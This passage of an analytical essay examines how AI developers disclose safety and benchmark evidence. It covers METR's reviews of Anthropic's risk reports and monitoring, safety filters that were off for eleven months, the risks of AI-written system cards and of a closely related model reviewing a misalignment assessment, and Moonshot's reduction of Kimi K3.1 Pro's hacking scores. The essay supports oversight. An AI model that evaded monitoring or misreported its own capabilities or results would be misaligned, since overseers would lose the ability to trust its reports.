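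Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The public version of the report lacked examples that made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

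METR had made a similar complaint in May about the February risk report. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers didn't think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from models automating research was very low. In November, with much more access, METR assessed the August report's section on the same subject. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so they could no longer help much with that question.

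In another case, a verdict depended on a safeguard that wasn't fully working. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its August report and downgraded its February verdict. No reader of the February report could have spotted the gap, because Anthropic hadn't noticed it either.

### Will system cards get worse as AI writes them?

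Some people in AI safety expect the quality of system cards to decline, partly because AI models may write them. They worry about the period when the models' drafts are good enough for a hurried team to accept but still contain serious mistakes. Before then, staff won't rely on the drafts, and afterwards they safely can.

The rest of the argument would apply even if people wrote every word of each card. Outsiders will have less time to examine each one, and more of the evidence will be secret. As models become more dangerous, developers will have a stronger incentive to mislead, because admitting the danger could lead to government action. But AI could help developers repeat more experiments and read far more of their test records than staff have time for.

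*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) offers evidence for both sides of the authorship question. The paper reports that Claude Fable 5 produced the analyses, the code and much of the text. A separate instance of the same model then audited the work and showed that its central claim was false. The published paper contains the corrected analysis, and the audit record is public. The pessimists worry about plausible but wrong work like the first analysis, and the optimists expect extra checking like the audit. But the audit happened only because the project's procedure included one, and a team rushing to launch might skip it. Two instances of one model may also share the same blind spots.

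Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors in the reasoning. But if the reviewing model is closely related to the models being assessed, its judgement is least reliable when those models are misaligned, which is what the assessment is supposed to rule out.

Mistakes in recent cards don't settle the matter. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected charts that named the wrong model, and it changed the effort level listed for Fable 5's best result on one benchmark. It also removed a quotation from the Mythos Preview card because the words came from a different model. People make such mistakes too, and Anthropic didn't explain how these arose.

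There is better evidence that outsiders have less time for review. Anthropic published major system cards in June, July, September and November 2026, so reviewers had about two months or less before the next one.

The evidence on incentives is mixed. In August Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and disclosed that its bioweapon filters had failed. A company determined to look safe would have avoided both. But none of Anthropic's ratings rose above "low", so we don't yet know how candid a developer would be if it found strong evidence of high risk.

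METR's reviews have become more critical. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. In a March 2026 review of a similar report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) found Anthropic's presentation of the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis. By May, it called Anthropic's support for one conclusion inadequate.

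This doesn't prove that the reports got worse, because the reviews cover different risks and METR had different access each time. More capable models also need stronger safety arguments, so a report of the same quality can be adequate one year and inadequate the next. *Anthropic Fable*, a blog post otherwise scathing about the company, concedes that the Fable 5 card is more internally consistent than the Mythos Preview card of two months earlier.

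### Good reasons to depart from the format

Developers have good reasons to withhold test questions and details that would help an attacker. Trade secrets are a harder case because secrecy also benefits the company.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The study reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That could be a safety reason, a commercial one or both, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more.

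But METR had kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know they can't work out METR's conclusions from the published evidence alone. By contrast, in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR could state that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions. Without these statements, readers might think the published evidence was equally complete in both reports.

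A developer may also need to replace a measure, as OpenAI did when it found that models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified. Moonshot changed only the harness when it tested Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, using its own instead of the official leaderboard's. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* also gives the model's score with the official harness, 67.3, which readers can use if they distrust Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Moonshot again used its own harness for K3 but reported every other model's best score from any harness, which made the comparison harder for K3.

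A developer does little harm by adding a test that no competitor reports, as long as it keeps the shared ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* compares K3's successor with competitors on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the new model scored 65.7%. It also reports a score of 61.2% on an internal coding benchmark. That score would mean little by itself, but Moonshot gives K3's score on the same test, 55.95%, so readers can at least see how much the company thinks the model improved.

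### Kimi K3.1 Pro's lower hacking score

In the same release, in October 2026, Moonshot reported that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking, a much less common disclosure. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. It did this because it planned to let anyone download the model.

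Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version without the cuts scored 57.2 points higher than K3, and the released model kept 47.7 of those points, or 83%. A reader who heard only that Moonshot had reduced the model's hacking skills might think it was less dangerous than K3, when it is far more capable.

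Moonshot's stated aim was the narrower one of not letting its open release "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts moved the model from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which fits that aim.

Moonshot had another reason to publicise the cuts. A week earlier, China had proposed restricting exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have planned the cuts well before then, since they affected training, but the proposal made this a good time to look responsible.

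In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a launch post, but pointed out that outsiders couldn't check any of its numbers until the company released the weights. Moonshot released them in early November, so anyone can now test the released model, but not the version without the cuts. Even if the 81% score is correct, it doesn't measure how easily someone could restore the missing skills with further training.

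### How to tell a justified departure from a convenient one

These cases suggest four checks.

**Did the developer announce the change?** Simula reports that Anthropic added a background measure that lowers its model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. This is probably the safeguard on developing frontier language models, which Anthropic described differently in a revision two days after publishing the card. Moonshot also weakened a model on purpose, but it told readers what it had done and by how much the score fell. Users who don't know such a measure is active can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or the safeguard. Outside testers can't either, and may publish a score that is too low.

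A departure is more credible if the developer explained it before knowing the results. Suppose a developer runs five benchmarks and has an even chance of beating its main rival on each. If it decides beforehand which one to drop, it will lead on half of the remaining four on average. If it waits for the results and drops one that it lost, the same model will lead on about 62% of them on average. OpenAI warned about contamination in SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and it would have been easier to believe if it had also said then what evidence would make it stop using the benchmark.

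**Did the developer report the old measure alongside the new one for at least one release?** Reporting both, as Moonshot did with the two harnesses for K3, lets readers separate an improvement in the model from a change in the test. A developer can do the same with a contaminated benchmark if it labels the old score as unreliable. The check doesn't apply to dangerous details, which a developer can't safely publish for another release.

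Outsiders can check some results by running the tests themselves. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own test of K3's hacking ability, and the model scored 32% on ExploitBench. CAISI could now run the same test on K3.1 Pro. When evidence is secret, readers have to rely on a group like METR that has seen it and can say publicly whether it mattered.

Here is how the checks apply to Moonshot's report and to the rating that Meta advertised for Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, which belonged to a version that customers never received:

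| Check | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Yes, with the size of the effect | Partly, in a note under a chart |
| Explained before the result was known | Not publicly | No |
| Old measure alongside | Yes, the score without the cuts and K3's score | No, Meta gave no rating for the released version |
| Open to outside checking | Partly, because the test and the version without the cuts are private | Yes, once Meta released the model |

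Llama 4 does better than Kimi on the last check, whether outsiders can test the departure, and that is how LMArena could show that the rating was misleading. Being testable doesn't justify a departure, but it gives outsiders a chance to find out whether it is justified. Meta's case is still worse, mainly because it left out the number customers needed, which made its model look better. Moonshot published the lower score of the model people would actually use.

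Moonshot's report still deserves some doubt. A lower hacking score can be good publicity when governments are worried about cyberattacks, and the higher the score before the cuts, the more responsible the company looks for making them. The 90.5% is therefore the number Moonshot had the most reason to exaggerate, and the one outsiders can't check. Moonshot could remove that doubt by letting an outside laboratory test the version it kept back.
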